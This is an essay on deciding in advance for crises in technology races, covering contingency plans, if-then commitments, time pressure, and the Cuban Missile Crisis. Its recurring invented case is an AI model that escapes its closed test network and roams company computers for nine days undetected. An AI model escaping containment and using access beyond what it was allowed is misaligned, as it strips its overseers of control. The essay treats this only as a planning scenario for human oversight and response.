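# Deciding in Advance for Crises in Technology Races

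## What does it mean to decide in advance?

Deciding in advance means settling, before a crisis, some of what one will do if it comes. The alternative is *improvisation*, choosing during the crisis without a prior decision to draw on. The choice between the two is especially hard in a *technology race*, a contest in which being first, or not being last, is worth so much that caution is a serious disadvantage. When a crisis occurs in a race, the people in charge may have only days or minutes to respond, every option may be bad, and rivals keep moving in the meantime.

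An invented case shows the difficulty. A *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) is testing a new model that nobody outside the company has seen. On a Friday afternoon, an engineer finds that the model has escaped its closed test network and has been using other company computers for at least nine days. Nobody knows what it did there or why. A full investigation would take about six weeks. The nearest rival is about three weeks behind, and the next stage of training starts on Sunday evening unless the chief executive halts it.

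She can stop, but the rival then takes the lead before the investigation ends, perhaps with a model that has the same fault and with fewer people looking for it. She can carry on while investigating, but that gives more computing power to a system her engineers don't currently control. She can tell the government, but she doesn't know which official would understand the report on a Saturday, and the news might leak or bring an order that freezes the whole company. Or she can tell the rival, which might save it from the same fault but also reveals that she may be about to stall, giving the rival a reason to speed up.

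The race is much of the reason her weekend is so bad. The warning comes late because the fault appears only in a system capable enough to have it, and by then the company has spent the money and told its investors. A six-week investigation would use up the company's three-week lead and leave it three weeks behind. But the three-week figure is a guess that her staff put together from job adverts, rumours and the rival's last release. If the lead is really four months, she has plenty of time to investigate, and if the rival has already caught up, she has no lead to protect. The rival is guessing about her in the same way, and each has some reason to hurry because the other might be hurrying.

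### From thinking to binding

Suppose the company had done some work on this in April. "We had a plan" could then mean that its staff had thought the crisis through, written a contingency plan, decided on an action and what would trigger it, or bound the company with a commitment device. People often confuse these four things.

People can think a crisis through without writing a plan. Six employees can spend a day playing out a model's escape, with one as the chief executive, one as the rival, and one as an official who has never heard of the test network. They might discover that only two engineers know how to shut the model down, and that both are usually on the same train by five on a Friday. The American economist Thomas Schelling defended exercises of this kind in a 1987 essay on war games. As the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes him, no amount of analysis lets a person "draw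 up a list of things that would never occur to him". Other players can think of some of those things. President Dwight Eisenhower said in a November 1957 speech, quoted by the Eisenhower Library, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. He overstated the case, because a written plan can still provide something useful, such as a phone number that works on a Saturday, but the thinking does have value of its own. However, it doesn't settle what the company will do, and if three of the six employees leave by the autumn, much of what the group learned will be lost.

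A *contingency plan* is a worked-out response to an event that may or may not happen. *Contingency planning*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes a process of making arrangements in advance, with clear roles and resources for specific actors, and adds that plans need regular updates and exercises. The company's plan for an escape might take four pages to set out who takes charge, which machines to disconnect and in what order, how to preserve the evidence, and whom to call in government. With it, ten people can start work at once instead of waiting for a meeting. The plan needs updating, because last year's network map can do real harm. It can also leave its owners feeling that they have answered the hard question, which is whether to stop. Often they have not, and all four pages may cover only how to stop.

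To decide in advance whether to act, the company has to choose a *trigger*, an observable condition that calls for a stated action. Nuclear power offers a clear model. Every operating American plant must have a scheme of emergency action levels, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing the plant in an emergency class, such as an Alert or a General Emergency. According to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, once a plant reaches a given level, its emergency plan and procedures specify the kind of response, which grows with the threat.

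An *if-then commitment* is a pledge to take a stated action when a stated trigger occurs. The company could pledge that if a model under test reaches any machine outside the test network without permission, the staff on duty will suspend it within the hour, and it will stay off until investigators have accounted for everything it did. A pledge to "take appropriate steps" if a model "proves dangerous" would leave people arguing on Friday night about whether the model is dangerous and what to do about it. With the network rule, an engineer can check a log and does not have to persuade the chief executive that nine days of wandering is serious. The rule can err in both directions. A mistyped address could send a harmless model outside the network and delay the company by six weeks. A model could also do something far worse without leaving the network, and the rule would not apply.

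The chief executive approved a clear rule in April, when the rival was four months behind, but she can still overrule it on Sunday. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: a plan that is best today is not the one its author wants to follow later. The remedy is *precommitment*, a choice made now that restricts one's later choices or attaches a penalty to them. An if-then commitment in an internal memo is a weak precommitment, because the only penalty for breaking it is some embarrassment. A *commitment device* is the contract, law, mechanism or public pledge that makes a precommitment hard to reverse.

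The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster wrote in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) that people bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves from knowing that they exist. The company could give an outside auditor one of the two keys needed to restart the model. It could also sign contracts that promise every customer a large refund if it restarts early, or require thirty days' notice for any change to the rule. Such a measure gives the April decision a fair chance of surviving Sunday, and gives outsiders who can see the measure some reason to believe the pledge. But the company gives up the freedom to act on what it learns. If the investigators find on Saturday that a faulty test script explains all nine days, the company still needs the auditor's key to restart the model.

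A company can also bind itself without having done any of the earlier work. A chief executive who publicly promises never to run a model that has escaped its test network stakes her reputation on that promise, possibly with little thought about what stopping would involve. If so, she has made it harder to change her response to a crisis she does not understand.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Writers on precommitment often return to a story in Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his men's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, they must tie him tighter. He explains this to the crew. When the song begins, he signals to them to free him, and two of them add more rope.

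The planning here consists of Circe's forecast, her instructions and the briefing of the crew. The binding is the rope, which removes an option from Ulysses. The wax comes close to Elster's method of keeping people from knowledge, since men who cannot hear the song have nothing to resist. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust (*Ulysses Unbound*, 2026). Ulysses gives them two contradictory orders, and ordinarily they would follow the later one. They follow the earlier one because he told them beforehand that they should. The company's engineers will need similar guidance if the chief executive who approved the rule in April tells them on Sunday to restart the model.

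The next part of the voyage is in some ways closer to the Friday case. After the Sirens, the ship must pass between Charybdis, a whirlpool that can swallow it whole, and Scylla, a monster who will seize six men. Ulysses asks Circe whether he can escape Charybdis and also fight off Scylla. She says he cannot, and that it is better to lose six men than the whole crew. So he faces the choice while he is still on shore and has time to ask questions. In the strait he steers as she advised, though no rope holds him to the plan as one did when he passed the Sirens. He does put on his armour against her instructions, and he doesn't tell the crew about Scylla because he fears they would stop rowing.

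Then they land on the island where the sun-god keeps his cattle, and the men swear an oath to leave the herds alone. They keep it while the food lasts. After a month of bad winds they are starving, and while Ulysses sleeps they kill the best of the cows. They know the god may sink the ship for it, but one of them, Eurylochus, argues that drowning is better than starving. Even the threat of death no longer deters them once keeping the oath looks worse, whereas the rope at the mast held Ulysses regardless of what he thought at the time.

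### Two economists in the 1950s

The modern idea has two sources, both from the mid-1950s. Schelling came to it through bargaining. In his short memoir *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea struck him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it work.

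Paradoxically, a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. Simply announcing that $16,000 is his limit convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling later applied the idea to nuclear strategy and, from the mid-1970s, to self-control, a history that *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces in detail. Foreign policy scholars call it "tying hands", which *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes as making it impossible or excessively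 costly to go back on a commitment.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which takes Ulysses's orders to his crew as an epigraph, shows that a person with no opponent may abandon his own best plan even when everything turns out as he expected. Someone who foresees this can bind himself, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty, or he can settle for the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz wondered why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people who are uncertain what they will want, or what opportunities will come along, are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

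The two uses differ in whether anyone else needs to know about the device. One of Strotz's examples is the Christmas Club, a savings plan with poor returns that people join to make themselves save. It works just as well if nobody else knows about it. Schelling's bet works only if the seller knows about it and understands it; otherwise, he wrote, the buyer has surrendered flexibility needlessly. A company can restrain its own chief executive in private, but if it also wants to influence a rival, it has to let the rival see the restraint.

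### Ways out, and who has to agree

Schelling also argued that a device of this kind can fail, because any "out" weakens the commitment. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The company's auditor might give way too, particularly if the company pays the auditor's fees.

The company may still want an *escape clause*, a written condition under which it may suspend its commitment. It could allow an early restart if the auditor and the investigators both certify that the cause was a fault in the tests. That would shorten a pause caused by the faulty script, but a determined chief executive could also use the time between Friday and Sunday to pressure the auditor and the investigators into certifying a fault.

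A *conditional pledge* is a promise of restraint that holds only while named rivals show the same restraint. It addresses the fear of stopping alone, which may be the strongest reason not to stop. But to apply it on Friday, the chief executive has to know what her rival is doing, and her guess could be off by months.

The company's safety team probably wrote the rule and the chief executive read it once, though so far this section has treated the company as one person whose moods change. *Adoption* means that the people with the power to carry out a plan have accepted it. They show this by giving staff the authority and resources to act, and by having them rehearse. In the Friday case, the engineer on duty could shut off the model without calling anyone, the budget could cover six weeks of idle computers, and staff would have practised the shutdown after five o'clock on a Friday, with the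 two people who know how to do it away.

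## How does extreme time pressure change decisions?

The chief executive in the Friday case has about fifty hours before the next stage of training starts. In April she could have spent weeks on the same questions. With so little time, she and her staff will take in less information, and they will probably also change how they decide. The company will spend many of the fifty hours on tasks other than deciding, such as finding the person with authority to halt a training run.

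### Choosing against a clock

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used a computer simulation to compare ten methods of choosing between options. To represent time pressure, it limited each method to a certain number of small mental steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. The most thorough method rates every option on every attribute, weights the ratings by importance and adds them up. On a scale where random choices score 0 and this method's choices without time pressure score 1, its score fell to 0.2 in one kind of problem when it was limited to 50 steps.

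A cruder method, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff, then moves to the next attribute. Its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Under the tightest limit, it beat the other nine methods in three of the four kinds of problem. The thorough method does badly in a hurry because it runs out of steps after studying a few options closely and ignoring the rest. If the chief executive spends all of Saturday deciding whether to stop, she may never consider whether to call the government.

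People make similar adjustments. Payne and colleagues gave 16 students sets of four gambles, with prizes of up to $9.99, and hid the odds and prizes in on-screen boxes that the students opened with a mouse. The students had unlimited time for half of the 40 problems and 15 seconds for each of the others. With the limit, they opened about 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent about half a second on each instead of two-thirds. They gave more of their attention to the most likely outcome, and they shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time. Their accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the best gamble and 0 is a random choice.

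Almost all of that loss came in the first 20 problems. By the second half of the session, the students did about as well with the limit as without it. Ten other students who had 25 seconds also did worse only at the start. They read faster and were perhaps a little more selective, but they didn't change their method. Payne and colleagues suggested that people first speed up, then narrow what they look at, and change how they choose only if they have to.

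So the damage was greatest when the problem was new, which is a concern for anyone facing a crisis for the first time. But these were small experiments with little money at stake. The students could also see every option and all the odds, while the chief executive has to work out her options and doesn't know the odds. The experiments are better evidence of how people save time than of how much worse a company's decisions would be.

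More deliberation does not always help. Decisions in a technology race rarely have a 15-second deadline, but every day of delay does some harm. *When time is money* describes two experiments with this kind of pressure. People who aimed for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than people who aimed to save effort, because being careful used up time that was worth money. Similarly, a six-week investigation could be a mistake if a two-week one would find the fault.

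### Firefighters who don't compare options

Experienced people may not need to compare options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviewers reconstructed each incident minute by minute and found 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type usually calls for. Officers compared two or more options at only 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and the officers often denied that they had decided anything.

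An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and oddly quiet. He did not understand why, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the water's effect did not match the fires he knew.

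Klein later described the usual process in more detail. A commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines how it would play out. If it seems likely to work, he does it. If not, he adjusts it or moves on to the next idea. This is much faster than comparing a list of options, and it suggests that experts can still make sound decisions when time is short.

However, the 1988 study describes how officers decided and does not show how often they were right. The researchers did not set out to judge the decisions, though they noticed errors in some. They also relied on the officers' memories, inferred some of the answers, and did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

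In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, agreed that people should trust intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of premature babies can often spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts get plenty of practice but have few reliable cues to learn from. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specific conditions.

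Feeling confident doesn't show that an intuition can be trusted. Kahneman and Klein warned that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a crude mental shortcut. They gave the example of veteran firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the building's steel has lost its heat shielding. The officers know fires, but they have had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

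A new kind of technology crisis mostly fails both conditions. Nobody at the company has seen this model escape before, so nobody has learned which signs matter, and feedback on the decision to stop or carry on might take months. But Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are expert in only some parts of their work. An engineer who has disconnected compromised servers many times can probably trust her instincts about which cable to pull first. Her instincts about what the model was trying to do deserve much less trust, as do the chief executive's about how the rival will react to a phone call. The danger is that people who are rightly confident within their expertise will sound just as confident outside it.

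### Teams under threat

A crisis also frightens people. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in similar ways, taking in less information and passing control to fewer people. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, explains that these changes push people back to the response they know best, which is why the idea is called the *threat-rigidity hypothesis*. That response may be right if the threat resembles earlier ones, but it can be disastrous if the threat is different.

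The three researchers based the idea on a review of earlier work, not new experiments. They also expected the opposite reaction from a group that blames itself for the threat or doesn't expect to win. In such a group, they thought, people would quarrel, leaders would lose control and dissent would grow. The company in the Friday case faces an outside threat from its rival and an inside one from its own failed test network, so we can't use the hypothesis to predict whether the staff would rally round the chief executive or turn on her.

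Later tests give the hypothesis some support. Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, asked 26 teams of three to plan a military evacuation. He told half of them that the oxygen in their room might drop to the level on a high mountain, and a physician described the possible side effects, including vomiting and fainting. The oxygen never changed. The threatened teams opened fewer of the messages that contained relevant but less obvious information. Their leaders took more control, the members discussed less, and their plans contained more errors. The difference in errors was about two standard deviations, which is very large, but the estimate is rough because each group had only 13 teams.

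Kamphuis then ran a similar exercise with 58 teams of officer cadets. Some teams first had a short training session on who knew what and how to combine that knowledge. Threat damaged coordination only in the teams without the training. He also noted that threat does not harm actions that simply follow a rule, which is one reason to use checklists and drills.

Other studies of threat and stress have found mixed effects. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* describes three studies in which group members who felt threatened held more rigidly to their first opinions. But according to the Simons Center, a 1991 experiment by Driskell and Salas found that leaders and members under stress became more open to information from each other. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to contribute to a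 shared pot, and fewer of them took a free ride when they faced possible electric shocks.

Laycock (2025) points out in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* that the threat often has nothing to do with the decision, which may partly explain the mixed results. Thin air has no bearing on the quality of an evacuation plan, for example, whereas the chief executive is deciding about the very thing she fears. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research and found that scholars had often strayed from the hypothesis's original assumptions and had yet to establish which threats cause rigidity and when. Planning for a leadership that listens to fewer people in a crisis is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that every leadership will do so.

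### Hours that nobody spends thinking

One incident in the firefighter study was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local crews had never dealt with anything like it. Several fire departments had to work together, and at first nobody was clearly in command, which quick thinking by one officer would not have fixed. The officers made many of their decisions in groups, over several hours. They had to compare options or invent a response at 12 of the 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. The fire was unfamiliar and the response was badly organised, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

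The company could lose its weekend in the same way. Suppose it takes four hours on Friday to work out who can halt the training run, because the chief executive thinks the board has to approve a halt and the board's chair thinks she can order one alone. Two directors are on planes, so the board can't meet until Saturday afternoon, 16 hours later. The directors then want to know whether a halt would breach any customer contracts, and the lawyers need ten hours to read them. These invented delays use up 30 of the 50 hours before anyone has discussed whether halting is a good idea, and it would barely help if everyone thought twice as fast.

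The company could have removed most of these delays in April. The board could have put the authority in writing, and the lawyers could have read the contracts. Neither task required predicting exactly how the crisis would begin.

Some delays happen because the necessary tools don't exist yet. When BP's Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, engineers had to design and build equipment to contain a leak about 1,500 metres underwater. Their first large containment dome failed because icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. They did not stop the flow until July, 87 days after the blowout. Oil companies then paid for capping equipment to keep ready for future blowouts. The company in the Friday case might also need a new tool, such as software that traces everything the model did on other machines. If its engineers start writing that software on Friday night, they will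 have to test it for the first time during the emergency.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the model for at least one proposal for AI crisis planning, shows unusually clearly how a few extra days can change a decision. On 16 October, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered advisers, later called the ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), and secretly taped many of their meetings.

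At the first meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk set out two broad approaches: destroy the missiles quickly by force, or build diplomatic pressure with allies. The military options were an air strike on the missile sites, a wider air strike that included airfields and air defences, and an invasion. In the transcript at the JFK Library, Kennedy says towards the end that they will certainly strike the missile sites, but leaves open how much further to go. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the meeting closed with an understanding that the Pentagon would study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion.

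The advisers also had to guess their deadline. They wanted to strike before the missiles were ready to fire, but the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) notes that intelligence officers found it hard to say whether any already were.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the general feeling at this stage favoured an air strike. He passed the president a note: "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." The memoir makes him sound like an early doubter, but another transcript of the tapes at the JFK Library shows that he wondered aloud at that evening's meeting whether the United States could find or stage an incident to justify going in. At the same meeting, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara outlined a middle course, in which the navy would stop further weapons from reaching Cuba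 while American aircraft kept watch on the island.

Opinion shifted unevenly over the next few days. In a 17 October memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, CIA director John McCone proposed a 24-hour ultimatum followed by a massive surprise strike. The group kept running into the same problems with bombing. It would kill Soviet soldiers and look like a great power's surprise attack on a small country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might retaliate against West Berlin. A blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but Kennedy could still bomb them if it failed.

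Late on 18 October, Kennedy dictated a private record of the day, noting that opinion had switched from a first strike to a blockade (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). But the next day the heads of the armed services still wanted a massive air strike without warning (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). On 20 October, Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare for an air strike by the following Monday or Tuesday (JFK Library, 1962, *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*).

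Kennedy checked the option of an air strike once more on the Sunday. In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), General Maxwell Taylor says that the air force could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. These were probably no more than 60% of the total, so even a successful strike might have left almost half of all the missiles intact.

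Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October, six days after the first meeting. He called it a "quarantine", partly because international law traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war. The Organization of American States, a group of countries in the Americas, voted to support it the next day. Uruguay's delegate abstained because his government had not yet sent him instructions. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public US promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that US missiles would leave Turkey.

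In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (December 1962), Kennedy said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently in the Cuban missile crisis if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. He had an obvious interest in praising his final choice, but his main point is supported by the tapes, which show that the group preferred a different option at first than it did four days later.

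We can't be sure that the first preference would have ended worse, because nobody tried it. It looks more dangerous now than it did then, because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. Time alone did not change the group's mind, since new photographs arrived during the week and new advisers joined the discussion. Kennedy had those days only because the news did not leak and the Soviets didn't know what he had seen. A company whose staff are already posting about the escaped model would not have that time.

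The Cuban missile crisis also partly counts against deciding in advance. The American armed forces already had plans for air strikes on Cuba and for an invasion, and Kennedy's military chiefs kept urging these options on him. The ExComm reached its eventual choice by arguing during the crisis. A company that spends April rehearsing one response could likewise find it easier to carry out that response on Friday than to ask whether it is the right one. The time in April helps most if people use it to compare several responses, as the ExComm did.

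Kennedy had also made a kind of commitment in September, when he publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. He didn't expect it to do so at the time. On the evening of 16 October, he told his advisers he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. But because he had said it would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger.

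## When does a single decision-maker gain by deciding early?

A decision-maker would gain nothing by binding herself before a crisis if she had unlimited time to think, her preferences never changed, and nobody else reacted to her plans. At each step she could choose whatever was best from there on, and those choices would add up to the best plan she could have written beforehand. Real people gain from deciding early because they don't meet these conditions, and because some responses take months to prepare.

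### Why an ideal decision-maker gains nothing

A simplified version of the Friday case has two decisions. On Friday, the chief executive chooses whether to investigate over the weekend, at a cost of 5. An investigation would show whether the escape came from a harmless error in the test (a 70% chance) or a serious fault in the model (30%). On Sunday, she either halts training, which loses 20, or continues, which loses nothing if the error was harmless and 100 if the model has a serious fault. The numbers are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

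She has six possible plans. The table gives each plan's *expected loss*, the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

| Friday | Sunday | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Don't investigate | Go ahead | 30 |
| Don't investigate | Halt | 20 |
| Investigate | Go ahead whatever the finding | 35 |
| Investigate | Halt whatever the finding | 25 |
| Investigate | Halt only if the fault is serious | 11 |
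| Investigate | Halt only if the error is harmless | 49 |

In April, she would plan to investigate and to halt only if the fault is serious. Suppose instead that she makes no plan. On Friday, she can foresee that on Sunday she will halt after a serious finding, because losing 20 is better than losing 100, and go ahead after a harmless one. She therefore expects to lose 5 plus 30% of 20, or 11 in total, if she investigates. If she doesn't investigate, the best she can do is halt and lose 20. So she investigates, and does what she would have planned in April.

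The same reasoning applies to larger decision trees. Her choice after a serious finding doesn't affect her loss after a harmless one, so the best plan must contain the best choice at every point. When she reaches any of those points, she sees the same numbers as in April and makes the choice she planned. She therefore gains nothing by binding herself to the best plan. Binding herself to a cruder plan makes her worse off. For example, if she has promised to halt after any escape, an investigation is pointless and she loses 20 instead of 11.

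In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) accept that choosing step by step works when outcomes depend only on the current situation and on past and present decisions. Their argument, and most of the case for precommitment, applies when that condition fails.

### Too little time to think

Suppose the company could face either of two types of crisis, which are hard to tell apart. In type A, option X loses 20 and option Y loses 100. In type B, X loses 100 and Y loses 20. After months of study, the company can write a rule for reading the signs, and following it leads to the right option 90% of the time. Its expected loss in a crisis is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28. If its leaders improvise for an hour instead, they choose correctly 60% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52.

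The rule saves 24 per crisis. If there is a 10% chance of such a crisis, the study is worth up to 2.4. More generally, the study's value is the chance of a crisis, times the improvement in accuracy, times the extra loss from a wrong choice.

| Change to the example | Saving per crisis | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2.4 |
| Improvisation is right 80% of the time | 8 | 0.8 |
| The rule is right only 50% of the time | −8 | −0.8 |
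| A wrong choice loses 40, not 100 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The chance of a crisis is 1% | 24 | 0.24 |
| The chance of a crisis is 50% | 24 | 12 |

The two losses, the two accuracies and the chance of a crisis are all guesses. A real company could reasonably estimate some losses from its contracts and computing bills. The accuracies are much harder to estimate, because few organisations face the same crisis often enough to count their mistakes. The experiments on time pressure don't supply them either. The example is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for deciding how much to spend. Planning is worth little if people improvise well, and following a bad rule is worse than having no rule.

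The example also assumes that both mistakes lose the same amount. Suppose instead that choosing X in a type B crisis loses 500, and that the two types are equally likely. If all the rule's mistakes are of this kind, its expected loss is 68, even though it is right 90% of the time. Leaders who are right only 60% of the time, but whose mistakes all consist of choosing Y in type A crises, have an expected loss of only 52. So a company should consider which mistakes its rule will make, as well as how many.

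None of this requires the company to bind itself. In a crisis, its leaders will still form their own opinion, and if their mistakes are unrelated to the rule's, they will disagree with the rule 42% of the time. The rule will be right in about six out of seven of those disagreements, so leaders who knew this would follow it willingly. But if they follow their own judgement whenever it differs from the rule, their accuracy falls back to 60% and the study saves nothing. Shortage of time is therefore a reason to have a contingency plan, but it is a reason for precommitment only if leaders are likely to overrate what they can work out in an hour.

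The philosopher David Gauthier drew a similar distinction in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He wrote that an ideal deliberator could not do better than to weigh the actual reasons for and against each action, but that real people sometimes do better with a good rule of thumb.

### Preferences that change

The chief executive may want something different on Sunday, even with plenty of time to think. Suppose restarting the model on Sunday would bring an immediate benefit of 60 by protecting the company's lead. Keeping it off would bring a benefit of 100 six weeks later, when the investigation is complete and the company has a system it can trust. Suppose also that she values a future benefit less the further away it is, dividing it by 1 + *w*/6, where *w* is the number of weeks until it arrives.

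In April, 24 weeks before that Sunday, the restart is worth 60/5 = 12 to her and waiting is worth 100/6 = 16.7, so she prefers to wait. On Sunday, the restart is worth 60 and waiting is worth 100/2 = 50, so she prefers to restart. Her preference flips three weeks before that Sunday, when each option is worth 40. It flips only because the benefits are closer, since she has learned nothing new and the benefits haven't changed.

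In Strotz's model of time inconsistency, a person is sure to confirm her earlier plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate. If each week of delay reduced the value of a benefit by 5%, waiting would be worth 73.5 on Sunday and the restart 60. In April they would be worth 21.5 and 17.5. Both values grow as the date approaches, but their ratio stays the same and so does her choice. Strotz called this the "harmony case", and someone in it has no reason to precommit.

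He thought most people start out with preferences of the other kind and learn to plan consistently from their parents and social pressure. He noticed that the US Army gave volunteers leave that began on the day they enlisted. Recruits could have put their affairs in order before signing up, so he thought the leave was meant to attract people who wanted the security of army life but didn't want to start right away.

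Gul and Pesendorfer describe experimental evidence that people choose a smaller, earlier reward when they can have it immediately, but prefer a larger, later one when both are delayed. They propose a theory of self-control to explain this, in which preferences remain consistent over time. The evidence comes from individuals choosing between rewards for themselves, so it only indirectly supports claims about a chief executive and her board.

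Fear could have the same effect as temptation. If a decision-maker fears losing the lead on Monday more than a disaster that might come in the autumn, she will give too much weight to the nearer loss.

It is not obvious that the April preference should win. Strotz compared a person's successive selves to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate, and he doubted that anyone could say whose wishes should count. But he suggested that people judge fairly well when comparing two distant dates, and that the decisions to worry about are those that bring a benefit now and harm later. This favours the April decision, because both the restart and the end of the investigation were then months away.

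The suggestion applies only if nothing else has changed. If a faulty script turns out to have caused the escape, there is no special reason to stick to the April decision. But someone giving in to temptation will often also say that the situation has changed.

### Options that take time to build

In a model of business investment that Kydland and Prescott use, equipment that a firm plans in one period becomes productive two periods later. Crisis equipment also takes time to prepare. Suppose the software for tracing an escaped model would reduce the loss to 10 in both types of crisis, but takes four months to write. The company can have it on Friday only if someone starts writing it by early summer.

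With a 10% chance of a crisis, the software is worth up to 4.2 to a company that would otherwise improvise, because it reduces the loss in a crisis from 52 to 10. A company that has the 90% rule would gain only 1.8 from the software, because its expected loss in a crisis is already down to 28. So a company can't add the 2.4 it gains from the rule to the 4.2 from the software. Once it has the software, it no longer needs to know which type of crisis it is in.

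This gain comes from acting early, not from binding. The ideal decision-maker would also write the software in April, because she would see that she might need it on Friday. People who plan only by discussing what they would do in a crisis can miss this, since they may assume they will have tools that nobody has started to build.

### What other people expect

In Kydland and Prescott's best-known example, a society would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. But if people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

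Choices that are sensible at each step can lead to a bad result. Suppose families gain 10 by living near the river, floods would do 60 of damage, and levees that prevent all of it cost 40. Once the houses are there, the government saves 20 by building the levees. The families expect this, so they build and gain their 10, while taxpayers pay 40, leaving society 30 worse off. If the government could not build levees, the families would expect to lose 50 on balance and would live somewhere else.

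More thinking time would not help this government, because it already makes the best choice at every step. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers can get into this position without being stupid, evil or short-sighted. People base their early decisions partly on what they expect the government to do later. The best plan at the outset would take into account its later policy's influence on those decisions, but once people have made them, the government no longer has a reason to consider that influence. Choosing step by step is as good as the best plan only if the later policy doesn't affect the earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome.

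The same thing can happen inside a company. Engineers who expect the chief executive to waive any halt once the money is spent have less reason to leave spare time in the schedule or build a secure test network. On Sunday, with customers waiting and no time to spare, waiving the halt may be the best choice left. A halt she could not waive would have changed what the engineers did in April. The next section deals with rivals, who also form expectations but have their own reasons to test a commitment.

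Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. They also suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. But they made an exception for emergencies, which is a serious gap for crisis planning because its rules are meant for emergencies.

A rule can prescribe different actions in different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes these flexible rules from flat ones, such as no flood relief at all. The 90% rule for type A and type B crises is flexible.

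### Can a person simply stick to a plan?

Changing preferences and other people's expectations give the chief executive a reason to bind herself. But doing so usually means giving something up, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person needs to bind herself or can simply decide in April and follow through.

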